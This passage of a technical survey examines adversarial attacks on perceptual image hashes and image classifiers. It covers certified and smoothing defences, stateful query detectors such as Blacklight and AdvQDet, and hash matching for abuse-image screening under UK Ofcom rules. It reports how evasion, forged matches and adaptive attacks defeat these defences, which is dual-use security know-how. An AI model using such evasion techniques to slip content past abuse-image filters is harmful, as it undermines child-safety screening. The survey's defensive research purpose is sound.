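Attacks with perturbations of roughly this size evaded the ordinary network on 89.2% of images, the adversarially trained one on 68.8% and CertPHash on 1.0%. Training CertPHash took about six hours on one graphics processor, five times as long as ordinary training, but computing a hash took no longer.

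These results come from photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels and use lenient match thresholds. For hashes modelled on PDQ, Yang and colleagues count up to 90 differing bits as a match, while services usually allow only 31. The looser threshold made evasion easier to rule out.

The proofs against forged matches are more limited still. The software worked backwards from each hash to find all the images that could produce a similar one, then checked whether the sets for two different images overlapped. It found no overlap in 95.4% of cases, but the method worked only with a small network and pictures of handwritten digits. For photographs, the researchers had to test with attacks instead of proofs. With changes of about 25 grey levels, they forged matches for 18.7% of images against CertPHash, only slightly fewer than the 21.7% against a network trained with adversarial training.

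#### The hash that matched everything

Two of the hashes that Sun and colleagues tested, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, are CertPHash models based on PhotoDNA and PDQ. At C-PDNA's false-match rate of 5.9%, a query against a registry of 10 million images would return about 590,000 false matches. C-PDQ matched every unrelated pair.

*RD-PHash*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, offers a likely explanation. It measured how evenly each bit is split between 0 and 1 across 1,000 photographs, on a scale where 1 means an even split and 0 means the bit never changes. PDQ scored 1.00, but two CertPHash versions of it scored 0.50 and 0.43. If all bits were equally uneven, a score of 0.43 would mean each has the same value in about 91% of images. Two unrelated images would then differ in 16% of their bits on average, which is within the 20% that Sun and colleagues accepted as a match.

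DINOHash's first training goal produced a constant hash. Because every image had the same hash, no modification could evade a match, but unrelated images matched too. A low evasion rate is therefore meaningful only alongside a low false-match rate.

#### Mixing the coefficients of PDQ

RD-PHash is a simpler defence for PDQ and pHash that needs no training. In both hashes, a few coefficients are usually large and most are close to the cut-off, where a small perturbation can flip their bits. Jiang and colleagues mix all the coefficients with a fixed random matrix before computing the bits. The matrix preserves the sum of their squares but spreads it more evenly across the coefficients.

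Suppose two coefficients are 10 and 1 and the cut-off is 0. An attacker can flip the second bit by changing its coefficient by slightly more than 1. Mixing the two coefficients into (10 + 1)/√2 ≈ 7.8 and (10 − 1)/√2 ≈ 6.4 raises the smallest change that flips a bit to about 6.4.

This reduced the number of bits that attackers could flip by up to 71%, even when they knew the matrix. The mixed version of PDQ still split its bits evenly. The researchers tested only attacks that try to flip as many bits as possible, not attacks that forge matches. A service would also have to recompute its whole registry, because the new hashes aren't comparable with existing PDQ hashes.

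### Voting over noisy copies

DualShield, which Sun and colleagues presented in August 2026, works with an existing hash and does not change its network. Its first component is randomised smoothing, which replaces a single comparison with a majority vote:

1. Add random noise to the reference and the query, hash both and apply the matching rule.
2. Do this 100 times with fresh noise and take the majority decision.
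3. Do it another 5,000 times and count how often the same decision occurs.
4. Calculate *p*, the lowest true share of such votes that is compatible with the count at 99.9% confidence.

If *p* is above one half, the certified radius is:

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.10, or about 25 grey levels. A share *p* of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations above its mean.

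The formula works because adding random noise spreads copies of a query over a wide region. An attacker who perturbs the query shifts that region, but after a small shift it still mostly overlaps the original. In the worst case, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ reduces the share of matching votes from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

If all 5,000 votes agree, *p* is 0.001 to the power of 1/5,000, or 0.9986. Φ⁻¹(0.9986) is 2.99, so the certified radius is 0.299. If only 4,000 votes agree, the radius falls to about 0.08.

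The first value is the highest that 5,000 votes can produce, and the average radius for seven of the eight hashes nearly equals it. Their true radii may be larger, but proving this would take many more votes. A radius of 0.4 would require about 218,000 unanimous votes. More noise would also increase the radius, but only if the hash could still recognise the noisier images.

A radius of 0.3 is tiny for the 512×512-pixel images in these tests. Image files usually store whole grey levels, so a perturbation within the radius could change at most about 5,800 of the image's 786,432 values, each by one level. The perturbation added to the handshake photograph, which changes values by up to 2 levels across the whole image, could be more than 20 times the radius that the guarantee covers.

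### Hardening images before publication

DualShield's second component changes the reference image. Before an agency publishes a photograph, software adds a faint pattern that makes the photograph's hash harder to attack. The agency then publishes and registers only this hardened version, so an attacker has to start from it.

The software finds the pattern in 200 small steps, changing no pixel value by more than 16 grey levels. At each step it simulates attacks and random noise, then adjusts the pattern so that altered copies match the reference more reliably and unrelated images don't match it. The method uses the same sensitivity that adversarial perturbations exploit, but to move the image away from the match boundary.

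The table gives the average success rate of white-box evasion across the eight hashes. The grey levels show how much each value would change if the perturbation were spread evenly.

| Cap on total size | Grey levels per value | No defence | Smoothing | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 26 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 180 | 52 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |
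| Average | | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |

At the largest cap, the attacks damaged the images so badly that few people would want the copies, so the results at the smaller caps matter more. At those caps, the two components together stopped nearly every attack. Smoothing alone reduced the average success rate of black-box attacks only from 20.6% to 18.0%, while both components together reduced it to 1.3%.

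The averages include the two CertPHash models, which attackers never evaded once smoothing was in place. Excluding those models, white-box attacks succeeded 58.4% of the time against smoothing alone and 15.8% against both components.

These caps are 130 to 600 times the certified radius, so the proof does not explain the low success rates. The attacker knew about the defence, but the attack appears to have targeted the hash itself, with the noise added only afterwards. An attack that averaged over the noise while searching for a perturbation might succeed more often.

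#### What the protection costs

Hardening made some hashes much worse at recognising ordinary copies. SSCD suffered most, with its average failure rate rising from 0.5% to 23.6%. These are its failure rates for the mildest version of several edits:

| Edit | No defence | Smoothing | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop keeping 90% of each side | 2.0% | 35.0% | 79.3% |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 1.3% | 31.7% | 69.0% |
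| Blur | 0% | 0.8% | 17.2% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |

The main reason to choose SSCD over PDQ is that it tolerates crops, and the defence removes most of that tolerance. Hardening probably makes SSCD's embedding depend on a fine pattern, which no longer has the same effect once a crop or rotation moves and resizes it. The loss varies by hash. With both components in place, HybridHash failed on only 0.5% of ordinary edits, and white-box attacks evaded it 1.0% of the time.

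Hardening also visibly changed some images. For DINOHash, the average LPIPS distance between the original and hardened images was 0.27, about four times the highest average for any invisible watermark in the October 2026 benchmark. A news agency might not accept such changes to its photographs. Weaker hardening would reduce the changes but also protect the images less.

Hardening can only protect images that the defender publishes, so it suits a press agency or an artist. It can't help a platform block abuse images already in circulation, because attackers have the originals.

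Smoothing is slow because each certified decision takes 5,100 comparisons, and each comparison requires hashing two noisy images. A service cannot do this for every reference in a large registry, so it would first have to find a few candidates with an ordinary search. An attack that pushed the true original out of those candidates would defeat the system before any vote took place. The service would also need to keep the reference images, or thousands of hashes of noisy versions of each.

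Most of the hashes had a false-match rate of 0% with the defence in place, but Sun and colleagues measured this on only 2,000 pairs of images. Even if the pairs were independent, a true rate of about one in 700 could still give no false matches in a sample of that size. A large registry needs a rate thousands of times lower.

### Hashes that guarantee a pixel test

Cryptographers have an approach that does not rely on a network's features. *Adversarially robust property-preserving hash functions* (LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2021) describes hashes that are much shorter than their inputs but still let anyone with two hashes compute a chosen property of the two inputs. In 2025, Asghar and colleagues applied this idea to images, using the hashes to test whether the pixel values of two images are within a set distance of each other.

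Comparing short hashes cannot correctly determine whether two images are close enough for every pair. There are more images than hashes, so some different images must share a hash. A third image can be close enough to one of them and too far from the other, but comparing hashes gives the same result in both cases, so one result must be wrong. An adversarially robust design instead guarantees that nobody with realistic computing power can find such a failure.

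Matching images by their average pixel difference would stop the faint perturbations that defeat neural networks. If a service accepts an average difference of up to 3 grey levels per value, a perturbation that changes each value by at most 2 cannot cause a miss. Knowing how the hash works doesn't help the attacker, because the match depends only on how much the pixels have changed.

But the guarantee covers only pixel distance, which is a poor way to recognise edited copies. The cropped copy of the handshake photograph no longer lines up with the original, so the hash would correctly give a large distance and the service would miss the copy. Brightening the photograph by 20 grey levels would also push the pixel distance over the limit.

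Raising the limit to 20 would accept the brighter copy, but it would also cause false matches. Suppose two product photographs show different small objects on a white background, and each object covers 5% of the frame. Even if the objects don't overlap and each differs from the background by 150 grey levels, the average difference between the photographs is only 15.

A service could use a strict pixel test to detect faint perturbations and a learned distance to detect crops. An attacker could still evade both by cropping the picture and then perturbing it.

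## Detecting adversarial images aimed at a classifier

The defences described so far protect a match between a new image and a reference image on file. A classifier usually has no reference image to measure a distance from, because an attacker can perturb a new photograph and upload only the perturbed file.

An adversarial image is hard to detect from the file alone, because a change of one or two grey levels is no larger than the noise in many ordinary photographs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noted that effective detection from single images had proved difficult and proposed monitoring everything a user sends. An attacker often has to submit many versions of one image, so each version can serve as a reference for the next.

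A distance is also useful when a service holds a trusted copy of the picture, or when a developer training a classifier has the clean images and can decide how far a perturbation may move them.

### The trail that an attack leaves

A black-box attacker often has to submit a slightly altered image, check the service's answer and alter the image again. Chen and colleagues tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. One needed an average of 14,720 queries per adversarial image, and the other needed 325,200. Some newer attacks need far fewer queries. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested seven attacks on larger photographs in *AdvQDet*, and the quickest needed an average of 108.

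Attack queries resemble each other far more than ordinary uploads do. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that the average pixel distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between random pairs of photographs.

### Two designs for a query detector

Chen and colleagues' detector stores an embedding of each query and compares it only with earlier queries from the same account. Blacklight stores hashes and compares each query with earlier queries from all users. A third detector, PIHA, has the same overall structure as Blacklight but uses a perceptual hash. The table compares the parts of all three detectors. Its description of PIHA comes from *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023).

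| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight | PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Embedding of 256 numbers | 50 hashes of short pixel segments | Perceptual hash of local patterns in small blocks |
| Memory | Separate for each account | One store for all users | One store for all users |
| Similarity rule | Small average distance to the 50 nearest past queries | More than 25 hashes shared with one past query | Small Hamming distance to the nearest past query |
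| Response | Close the account | Reject the query | Reject the query |

#### Averaging over an account's history

Chen and colleagues chose an embedding because a small shift or rotation changes the pixel distance between two images dramatically. They trained their encoder on pairs of images with this loss:

loss = ‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²)

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the embeddings of a picture and an edited version of it, and *e*₃ and *e*₄ are the embeddings of two different pictures. If the first pair is 1 apart and the second pair is 2 apart, the loss is 1 + (10 − 4) = 7. Training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second pair apart until they are √10, or about 3.2, apart.

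For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest embeddings from the same account and averages their distances. Averaging prevents an alarm when someone uploads the same photograph twice, because the other 49 distances remain large. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger an alarm if a user submitted them in random order. Even this rate may be too high if an alarm closes an account, since a customer who sends 1,000 varied pictures would trigger one false alarm on average.

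Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but the faster one triggered 288 alarms per adversarial image and the slower one 6,377. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs about as many accounts as there are alarms. The detector clears an account's history after each alarm and needs 50 saved queries before it can raise another, so it can flag at most one query in 51. The attacks triggered alarms at almost exactly that rate.

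Attackers who knew about the defence and disguised their queries triggered fewer alarms. Even the most effective disguise triggered 97 alarms per adversarial image, compared with 12 when the researchers replaced the encoder with plain pixel distance.

Chen and colleagues estimated that storing 100 hours of queries from a customer using Google's image service at its maximum rate would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost $0.14 a month. Storing embeddings exposes less of the users' pictures than storing the files would, although inverting the embeddings can recover some of the content.

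#### Counting identical pieces

Blacklight returns to exact comparison, but applies it to small pieces of an image. It processes each query in five steps:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Write all the values in one long row.
3. Take every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for larger images, and compute its cryptographic hash, mixed with a secret random value.
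4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any single past query.

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. A small change that pushes one value into the next rounding step alters at most 20 of those runs and, on average, fewer than one of the 50 hashes kept. Because the hashes are sorted, the same image always gives the same 50, and the secret value stops an outsider from predicting which ones.

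Li and colleagues also calculated how often two images should match. Suppose each image has *N* hashes, of which *D* differ between the two. The probability that more than 25 of the 50 kept hashes agree is at most:

Σ C(*N* − *D*, *k*) × C(*D*, 50 − *k*) / C(*N*, 50), summed over *k* from 26 to 50

The chance of drawing at least 26 shared hashes in a random sample of 50 is very close to 1 if 20% of the hashes differ, and below one in a million if 80% differ. The match rates that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 were close to this limit.

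In tests with five attacks on four image collections, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it flagged 95% to 99.9% of the attack queries. It first flagged a query after 2 to 7 queries for four of the attacks and after 48 for the fifth. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

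Li and colleagues then compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10, using an attacker who continues from a new account after each alarm. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged under 2% of the queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Blacklight flagged 69% to 99.6% of the queries, and none of the attacks succeeded. The gap is weak evidence about the quality of the encoder, because Chen and colleagues' detector clears its history, which limits it to flagging about 2% of queries however well it measures similarity. The comparison does show that closing accounts is a weak response when new accounts are easy to get.

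Blacklight is also faster than the older detector. It searches 100,000 past queries in a few milliseconds, and its search time stays about the same as the store grows, while the older detector's search time grows in proportion to the number of stored queries. Each set of 50 hashes takes about 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need less than 2 gigabytes. The service empties the store regularly, for example once a day. Li and colleagues estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to attack one image.

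### False alarms from ordinary users

Li and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for Blacklight, but on test sets of at most 50,000 images. Blacklight compares each query with every stored query, so unrelated images have more chances to match as the store grows, as in a registry for copy detection. With a million stored queries, the rate could be up to about 20 times higher.

Real uploads also contain many more near-copies than a research collection does. Thousands of people may upload the same meme or press photograph, and Blacklight would flag every copy after the first if the files were nearly identical. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare queries one pair at a time because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar.

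Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on series of successive stills from fixed cameras. Blacklight flagged 96 of 100 series as attacks when the protected classifier was trained on ImageNet, and all 100 when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10. It also flagged 18 of 100 series of unrelated ImageNet photographs.

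### Defences after the adaptive attacks

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that making attacks adaptive could raise their success rate against both designs from almost 0% to almost 100%. Later defences therefore have to withstand adaptive attacks as well as limit false alarms.

AdvQDet replaces the hashes with embeddings from a version of CLIP that Wang and colleagues trained to give similar embeddings to edited and perturbed copies of an image. For larger photographs, it flags a query if its cosine similarity to any past query exceeds 0.9. The researchers compared it with Blacklight and PIHA, using seven ordinary attacks on five image datasets and six adaptive attacks on two. The table gives averages.

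| Detector | Attacks detected within 5 queries | Queries before detection | Ordinary attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 50% | 27 | 1% | 87% |
| PIHA | 39% | 51 | 5% | 86% |
| AdvQDet | 99% | 2.7 | 0% | 0% |

The older detectors also stopped nearly all ordinary attacks, so AdvQDet's advantage against them is mainly speed. Its results against adaptive attacks matter much more. It also detected attackers who had full access to its encoder but not to the classifier, usually within five queries, although their images had slightly lower similarity scores.

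None of the paper's three performance measures includes false alarms. This is a serious gap, because CLIP embeddings of different but similar pictures can lie very close together, as the tests on product photographs showed. AdvQDet may limit the harm, because the service can repeat the answer it gave to the earlier, similar image instead of rejecting a flagged query. An attacker then learns nothing new, and someone who uploads a popular meme gets the usual result. But if the two pictures should have different labels, the second user gets the wrong one.

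The embeddings need more space than Blacklight's hashes. Each takes 2,048 bytes, so storing them for 100 million queries takes about 200 gigabytes, or half that with less precise numbers. Comparing one query with a million others took 8.3 milliseconds on a graphics card, or 2.6 with the less precise numbers.

#### Checking whether the scores follow a trend

In a June 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues address false alarms with a second test. Their system first collects similar queries, using a method like Blacklight's but with more randomness. For each query in the series, it then examines the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the first query. These confidence scores tend to drift during an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. The scores for a series of camera stills should vary without a pattern.

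The system measures this with the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones. For *n* scores, the test calculates:

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × Σ *r*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*), summed over the gaps *k* being tested

Here *r*ₖ is the correlation between scores that are *k* queries apart. With 15 queries and only the gap *k* = 1, a correlation of 0.7 gives a *Q* of 8.9, and about 0.3% of patternless series would have a value at least this high, compared with about 39% for a correlation of 0.2, where *Q* is 0.73. The system runs the test only once it has at least 15 similar queries, and raises an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%.

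The researchers mixed attack queries with 5,000 unrelated pictures and 2,000 camera stills. These are the average results on ImageNet:

| Detector | Attack queries flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the stills, so its false alarm rate would be much lower on a service that receives few stills. The researchers also shuffled the stills, which removed any natural trend in their scores and made the second test easier to pass. The separate test with successive stills is better evidence, and the new system flagged none of its 100 series. Even so, a camera that records nightfall or an approaching car might produce a steady drift in the scores.

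The extra test delays detection. The system needed about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, whereas Blacklight needed fewer than ten for most attacks in Li and colleagues' tests. An attack as fast as the one that needed 108 queries would have made over 40% of its queries by then. The system processes each query in about 5 milliseconds.

Two adaptive attacks, each tried on 20 ImageNet images, never succeeded against the new system's first stage within 50,000 queries, but succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time. With only 20 images per attack, a true success rate of up to about 14% could still produce no successes. Chen et al. and Li et al. had also tested their detectors against attackers who knew the design, but other researchers later found stronger attacks, so the 2024 and 2026 results may not hold up either.

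### Attacks without a trail

Query detectors cannot detect an attacker who designs a perturbation using a different model and uploads only the finished image. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial images from several other models. In one test, transferred perturbations fooled an ordinary classifier 73.8% of the time but the adversarially trained one only 14.4% of the time. The trained classifier misclassified about the same share of clean images, 14.6%, so the attack caused essentially no extra errors. However, the training had almost doubled the error rate on clean images, from 7.8%.

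Some attackers will accept any image that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier is 92% accurate, someone who tries unrelated images will find an error after about 13 attempts on average. These images need not resemble one another, so a similarity detector would have no match to flag.

### Comparing a suspect image with a trusted copy

Sometimes a service has the clean original, such as an identity photograph on file or a picture that investigators secured as evidence. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, January 2026) uses such a copy to look for adversarial patches on faces. These small patterns make a recognition system misidentify a person. In one set-up, the patches measured 50×50 pixels on 178×218 pictures, or about 6% of the frame.

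The system converts both pictures to greyscale and computes four hashes of each: the average hash, pHash, a wavelet hash and a difference hash, which compares the brightness of neighbouring points. It flags the suspect picture if any of the four Hamming distances exceeds 5 bits. Using several hashes makes sense because a patch that barely affects one may flip many bits in another.

The system also compares the pictures with SSIM, divides them into segments and checks whether the classifier's label has changed. Any one of these tests can raise an alarm. Sayyafzadeh and colleagues report that the system detected all 500 patched images, but this result comes from SSIM alone. The images scored between 0.935 and 0.958, where 1 means identical, and the system flagged anything below 0.98. The researchers do not give an overall detection rate for the hashes or a false-alarm rate for any of the tests.

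False alarms are likely if the suspect picture has had ordinary edits. In McKeown and Buchanan's measurements, a watermark in one corner changed about 8 of pHash's 64 bits on average, and a mild crop changed about 11. A 5-bit limit would flag both. Flagging a picture when any one of four hashes exceeds the limit increases the risk. If each hash wrongly flagged 2% of harmless copies and the errors were independent, the combination would flag nearly 8%.

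The method is also unsuitable for a face login, because a new photograph of the same person is not a copy of the one on file and would have very different hashes. It detects patches because they are large and visible. A faint pattern across the whole picture can fool a classifier while hardly changing any of the hashes, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would be a better check for such patterns. A service that only needs the right label can more simply run the classifier on the trusted copy.

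### Using LPIPS to decide what a classifier should withstand

Developers training a classifier to resist attacks must first define which perturbations it should resist. They usually do this by limiting either the change to each pixel or the total change, but a classifier trained this way may fail against other kinds of attack. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a classifier to resist small changes to each pixel. It labelled 55.7% of images correctly under that attack, but only 4.6% under an attack that slightly warped the picture.

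They proposed a limit based on visibility, with LPIPS as a stand-in for human vision. The classifier *f* trains on the most damaging version of each image within a fixed distance:

minimise the average of: the largest value of loss[*f*(*x*′), *y*] over all *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε

Here *x* is the clean image, *x*′ is a perturbed version, *y* is the correct label and ε is the limit. The distance *d* is the square root of LPIPS with all channels weighted equally, so a limit of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the usual scale. The researchers computed *d* with either a separate AlexNet or the classifier itself. When they used the classifier, the limit shifted during training.

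LPIPS helps because it gives similar values to different kinds of change that are about equally visible. A slight warp moves every edge and can change many pixels a lot, while faint noise changes each pixel only a little. A pixel limit loose enough to include the warp would also allow very heavy noise, and training the classifier against such noise would greatly reduce its accuracy.

To check that LPIPS reflects how visible a perturbation is, the researchers collected about 14,000 judgements from people who saw the original and perturbed versions of an image for one second each. The perturbed images came from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The share of pairs that people called different correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet.

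The next table gives classifier accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet. An image counts as correct in the third column only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five attacks: small changes to each pixel, a small total change, changes to the JPEG data, warping and recolouring. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest attack within the LPIPS limit.

| Trained to resist | Clean images | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS-limited attack |
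|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Small changes to each pixel | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| A small total change | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS-limited changes, using AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| LPIPS-limited changes, using the classifier | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

LPIPS training more than doubled the best competing result under the five attacks, although it had used none of them. On CIFAR-10, it did better than training directly on all the test attacks (27.8% against 21.4%) and took a quarter of the time, but its accuracy on clean images was lower (71.6% against 84.0%). On ImageNet, the best classifier still misclassified two-thirds of the images under the five attacks and nearly all of them under the strongest attack of the kind it had trained on.

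Another objection is that LPIPS is unreliable for setting the limit, because small perturbations can change its distances sharply, as the attacks on it showed. If LPIPS assigns a large distance to a barely visible change, that change falls outside the limit and the classifier never trains on it. An attacker, who has no reason to stay within the limit, can still use the change because it is hard to see.

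LPIPS can also assign too low a distance to small local changes that matter. Changing a digit on a distant road sign may keep the image within the distance limit, and training would then teach the classifier to ignore the change.

Laidlaw and colleagues' study with human viewers answers only part of this objection. It included two attacks that searched for the most damaging image within an LPIPS limit, and LPIPS still tracked what people saw. But none of the seven attacks was designed to raise the LPIPS distance while keeping the change invisible, so the study did not test the weakness that the later studies found. A more robust metric such as R-CLIP might set a better boundary, but it would have to track human vision across warping and recolouring as closely as LPIPS did.

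## Use on platforms, in provenance checks and in training data

Provenance services, platforms that screen uploads and developers who clean training data all apply the same matching rule. They use different distances because they have different references and respond differently to a match.

| Pipeline | References | Usual comparison | After a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload screening | Hashes of known illegal images | Exact hash, then perceptual hash | Removal, with human review of doubtful cases |
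| Provenance | Fingerprints of images with signed records | Watermark or fingerprint | A candidate record for the reader to check |
| Training data | Other images in the collection, and hash lists | Exact or perceptual hash, then embedding | Deletion |

### Upload screening and shared hash lists

Few organisations may lawfully keep a collection of child abuse images, so most platforms check uploads against shared hash lists instead of the originals. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK non-profit, has hashed such images since 2015. Once its analysts confirm that an image is illegal, the IWF adds the hash to a list for companies and police. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, they can then block copies without viewing, storing or sharing the original. The list gained hashes of 317,101 new images and videos in 2025, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

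A platform typically looks up the exact hash of an upload first, because this is fast and almost never wrong. If it finds nothing, it computes a perceptual hash and searches the list for codes within the match threshold. Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* says the UK codes of practice recommend perceptual hashing to detect abuse images.

Learned distances recognise more cropped copies than hash-based distances do, but they are harder to use with a shared list. Everyone who uses the list has to run the same algorithm, and changing it means recomputing the list from the original images, which only a few organisations hold. A leaked list of embeddings would also reveal more about the images than a leaked list of short hashes.

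#### Ofcom's new rules

The UK's first codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025. Since then, enforcement has led smaller services to adopt hash matching. For example, Ofcom's *enforcement programme into measures being taken by file sharing and file storage* describes two services under investigation that were redirecting users to a third, Pixeldrain. Pixeldrain adopted perceptual hash matching after Ofcom contacted it.

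Ofcom announced stronger rules on 16 November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). Pornography sites will have to match uploads against lists of known abuse images, and other platforms will have to use the same technique for terrorist material, according to *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), a press release from the UK culture department (DCMS). Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

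In May 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. The *draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice* apply to high-risk services that are mainly pornographic, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and to large services at medium risk. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 1st June 2026* (2026) allows "demonstrably equivalent tools" in place of perceptual hashes, so a service could use a learned distance if it could show that the distance worked as well as a perceptual hash.

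For intimate images shared without consent, Ofcom recommends a database such as StopNCII. People who fear that someone will share a picture of them can hash it on their own device without uploading it. Nobody at StopNCII sees the picture, so a platform that finds a match has to check whether the image is intimate at all, whereas IWF's analysts have already assessed the images on their list.

#### Human review after a match

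DCMS says that platforms can remove a matched image "without anyone having to see it first". This spares moderators from viewing it, and IWF adds that every extra viewing can revictimise the child shown. Removal without review is reasonable for exact matches with a vetted list. However, unrelated photographs can have the same perceptual hash, although IWF describes each hash as "completely unique".

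Suppose a list has 3 million hashes and the false-match rate per pair of images is one in a trillion, far lower than the October 2026 benchmark could measure. On average, three in a million unrelated uploads would still match a hash on the list. A platform with 100 million uploads a day would wrongly remove about 300 lawful pictures each day.

The November rules make such errors more serious. Martin reports that platforms must permanently ban adults they find sharing abuse material, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images. A platform can restore a wrongly blocked picture fairly easily, but a wrongly banned user may come under suspicion of a grave crime. It would therefore make sense to block a near match immediately but have a trained reviewer check it before any ban.

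### New images have no entry to match

A hash list can only contain images that somebody has already found and assessed. Generative AI makes this limitation more serious because each new picture has a new hash. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. If the second half is similar, the 2026 total will be about 2.8 times the 2025 total.

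These images are still a small share of the total. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, which gives a slightly different count for 2025, puts them at 4,586 of 449,298 abuse images, or 1%. IWF can count only the images it finds, so the figures don't show how many exist, and changes in where analysts look could explain part of the increase.

Under UK law, generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs count as photographs, and IWF adds them to its hash list after assessing them. The list can therefore stop a generated image from recirculating, but not from appearing for the first time. It also can't help when someone makes a fake from a child's holiday photograph, because the original photograph is innocent and appears on no list, though the fake may look very similar to it. Children's reports of such fakes to Report Remove, a service that works to block explicit images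 of children, had exceeded the 2025 total by October 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026).

#### What classifiers add

A classifier uses an image's content and needs no reference image, so it can flag an image that nobody has seen before. But new abuse images are rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100 million uploads are new abuse images, and a classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 abuse images and about 100,000 lawful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more abuse.

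A classifier therefore works best for finding images for people to assess. Once an analyst confirms a new image, its hash can go on the shared list, and every member can block further copies without running the classifier or repeating the human review.

Ofcom's November rules require large platforms to detect previously unseen abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. Martin writes that Ofcom dropped a plan to require automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for abuse images. For encrypted chats, platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that British police have identified. Ofcom acknowledged that this could interfere significantly with privacy.

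### Scanning on users' devices

A platform's servers can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so they can't hash the pictures people send in them. Client-side scanning instead checks pictures on the user's phone or computer before the message is encrypted. Apple announced such a system, using NeuralHash, in 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after criticism.

Supporters of scanning messages before encryption argue that no other method can find abuse images in encrypted messages. Security researchers and privacy campaigners reply that such scanning defeats the purpose of encryption, even if nobody reads the message in transit. They also object that users can't check which images are on a hash list. A government could demand that a protest poster or a banned cartoon be added, and the software would flag it just as it flags abuse images.

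To make it harder for one government to add an image secretly, Apple planned to include only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions. But this safeguard was a company policy, and a law could require Apple to change it.

A stronger reply to the objection about errors is that Apple planned to act only when an account had about 30 matches, and then to have a person review them. Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million photographs. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photographs would have 0.1 false matches on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of 30 would be practically zero. Real errors are not independent, since someone may take 40 nearly identical photographs in a row, but the rule would still prevent most accidental accusations. The drawback is that Apple would not review accounts with fewer than about 30 known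 images.

A threshold on the number of matches doesn't stop deliberate false matches, because someone could send a victim 30 forged ones. Researchers produced forged matches for NeuralHash, and Apple planned to compare flagged images with a second, secret hash on its servers. That check and the human review would protect victims of forgery quite well. Neither would help against evasion, since an attacker can use the software on the device to work out how to alter an image so that it is never flagged. Client-side scanning would therefore mainly catch people who make no effort to avoid it, but it would affect the privacy of everyone who uses the device.

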